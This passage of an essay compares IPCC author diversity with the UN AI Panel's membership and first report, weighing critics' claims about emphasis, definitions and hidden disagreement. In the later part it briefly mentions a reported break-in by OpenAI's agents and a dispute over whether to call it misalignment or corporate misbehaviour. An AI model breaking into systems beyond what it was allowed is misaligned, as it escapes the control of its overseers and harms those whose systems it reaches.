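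Caretta and Maharaj (2024) drew on their own experience of AR6 in *Diversity in IPCC author's composition does not equate to inclusion*, a two-page comment on how the IPCC could improve both the diversity of its authors and the inclusion of different disciplines. Shobha Maharaj also led *Adverse Climate*, a longer essay that collects first-hand accounts from AR6, mainly from Working Group II. The accounts describe barriers facing authors from the Global South, non-native English speakers, early-career scientists and people outside academia.

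These accounts cannot show how common such experiences were, and the two publications are not independent of each other. But Working Group II had a larger share of women than the other two groups in AR6, so its better gender balance did not prevent serious complaints. When colleagues ignore an author, the report loses the knowledge that justified the appointment, and both expertise and representation suffer.

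The IPCC has started to address how teams work. It hired the consultancy Ernst & Young to train authors and Bureau members in inclusive working, starting in December 2025. Draft recommendations from its Geneva expert meeting include monitoring speaking times, allowing silent periods for writing, and making hybrid meetings the default. Some of these cost very little, and silent writing seems especially promising because it lets people who need longer to compose a sentence in English make their point before the fastest speaker settles the matter.

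### Whether balance wins acceptance

Standring argues that the IPCC's authority depends on governments accepting its reports as well as on the reports' accuracy, and that governments accept them partly because they believe the experts represent a range of views. One contributor told researchers that half a dozen white European men could write a good climate report, but it would have a fraction of the impact. Insiders' views are worth considering, but interviews with them don't show why governments accepted the reports.

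The AR6 record suggests that a government does not need its own experts on the team to accept a report. Countries that the World Bank classes as low or lower-middle income, a group that includes India, supplied only 14% of AR6's authors by Standring's count, yet the plenary, which works by consensus, accepted every volume. Similarly, most of the states that voted for the UN AI Panel's members had no national on the panel. Governments may be satisfied with a broad regional spread, or they may care more about what the report says.

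Balance is not enough to secure agreement. The AR7 teams are the most geographically mixed the IPCC has had, yet governments cannot agree when the reports should appear. Different authors would probably not have prevented that dispute, because it is about deadlines. Less balanced teams might have given reluctant governments another reason to object, but there is no way to test this.

A balanced panel could reassure delegates without affecting public trust. Delegates know which countries have authors, and they bargain over the text. Most people will never see the list of authors, and they hear about a report through journalists or politicians. Some readers might also care more about whether the authors work for oil or AI companies than about where they were born.

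An experiment could measure how a panel's regional balance affects public trust by giving randomly chosen groups the same findings with different descriptions of the panel. If trust rose when the description mentioned several regions, that would support the case for balance, but it would not show that a foreign ministry would react the same way. To study governments, researchers would have to look at their comments and votes, where the effect of who is on the panel is much harder to separate from a country's economic interests.

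### The AI panel's first report

The UN AI Panel's preliminary report allows an early comparison of the panel's members with what they wrote. The panel's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. It also warns that governments that wait for conclusive evidence before regulating AI may act too late. The seven domains include human rights, economic effects and child safety, as well as the science of AI.

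Tucker and colleagues objected that the report focuses on the most advanced systems and catastrophic risk, and covers the inequalities and everyday harms of existing AI in much less depth. They argued that these emphases "mirror the research agendas" of some of the panel's most prominent members, though they did not question those members' integrity. They also complained that the panel had not explained how it chose and ranked its topics, so readers could not tell whether the ranking reflected the evidence or who was on the panel.

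The resemblance holds, at least for Yoshua Bengio, the co-chair who leads an AI safety organisation. It is weak evidence of undue influence, because people who think a risk is serious tend to study it, and they may be right. The panel's other co-chair, Maria Ressa, is a journalist, and information and democracy also have their own domain. Nearly three quarters of the members are in computer science, so the emphasis may come from the discipline as a whole rather than from one or two famous people. A published method for ranking topics would help distinguish these explanations.

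Tucker and colleagues also criticised the report for dwelling on untested governance frameworks instead of building on existing rules, such as the EU's AI Act and China's binding rules on algorithms. The panel's membership is a plausible explanation, since no member's biography describes an academic post in law. A panel with three specialists in technology regulation might have written that part differently, but it might also have reached the same conclusion, because existing laws can fail to keep up with new models.

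In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) traced the problem to the report's definition of AI, which describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". An earlier definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, included "human-defined objectives". Salvaggio argued that leaving people out of the definition draws attention away from the companies that build the systems, and linked this to Bengio's concern about systems that act in ways their designers do not anticipate.

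The link to Bengio is the weakest part of this argument. By Salvaggio's own account, the OECD dropped the words "human-defined" in 2023, well before the panel existed. The panel went further by removing any mention of objectives, but it was following a trend in official definitions. Salvaggio also acknowledges that the report elsewhere names design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm.

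### Missing disagreement

If balance is meant to include a range of views, a more serious criticism is that the report hides disagreement. Tucker and colleagues described its conclusions as a smoothed consensus, with only a note that "no member endorses every point". Readers learn that members disagreed, but not about what, how strongly or why.

Suppose 35 members thought a risk was urgent and five thought the evidence was poor. All 40 might accept a sentence calling the risk "a growing concern", but a minister would learn less from it than from either group. The report would contain almost nothing of what the five knew, even though they had taken part in the discussion. In that case, even careful selection of members with different views would do little for the reader.

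There are reasons to judge the report leniently. The members had under five months to produce it and were still settling their own procedures, and agreeing on a broad statement is quicker than documenting a dispute fairly. The panel presents the report as the beginning of its work and plans to build on the evidence through consultations. The next annual report, due to inform the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, will be a fairer test. Tucker and colleagues suggested setting out competing positions with the basis for each and using consistent language for how certain a finding is, neither of which would require changing the membership.

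The September brief led to a similar dispute over emphasis. The panel's press release presented the break-in by OpenAI's agents as a case where risk factors for losing control of AI combined. In October, three of the panel's critics replied with an article whose title contrasted the panel's term, "misalignment", with theirs, "corporate (mis)behavior".

The incident can support both readings, because the agents did something they should not have done and a company had decided how to test them and what they could reach. An alignment researcher will naturally start with the agents' behaviour, while someone who studies industrial accidents might start with the company's precautions. The choice also affects policy, since the first approach points towards research on safer models and the second towards inspections or liability. The brief covered a real and recent event, so its subject alone is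 not evidence that members were pursuing their own research interests.

### Forty members and a very large subject

The AR7 teams average about 15 authors and review editors per chapter. If each member of the UN AI Panel worked on only one of the seven domains, the domains would average fewer than six people each, and a domain such as "science, health, education and agriculture" covers more than many IPCC chapters. Members can work on several domains, but then they have less time for each. The panel's 40 members can write a useful overview, but they cannot also check the details of every field themselves, particularly in a single year and without pay.

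Working groups would help to organise the work but cannot supply knowledge that none of the members has. The panel needs outside experts for that, and they could fill the role that contributing authors have at the IPCC. A specialist in farm machinery, for example, could draft two paragraphs on AI in agriculture without taking a seat for three years. Scientists who wrote AR6's physical science volume also saw more contributing authors as one way to cope with a growing literature.

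Somebody on the panel still has to judge whether the outsider's paragraphs are sound, and in economics that task would fall largely to Leslie Teo. A panel with one economist can bring in ten more, but it may struggle to choose between them when they disagree. Panels should try to have at least two members who can follow each major field, and use outsiders for the narrower questions within it.

Outside experts can also upset the balance that selectors achieved. The IPCC's four aims do not cover contributing authors, and a chapter's authors may ask colleagues they know. If members of the UN AI Panel did the same, a geographically mixed panel could rely on advice from a few American and European universities.

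The panel could reduce this risk by first approaching the unsuccessful applicants for its seats, who were willing to work unpaid. Tucker and colleagues also want the panel to publish the evidence it receives and its responses to expert feedback. If it named the contributors too, readers could see whose knowledge filled the gaps and point out what was missing. An economist in Nairobi, for example, might notice something that economists in Boston had missed.
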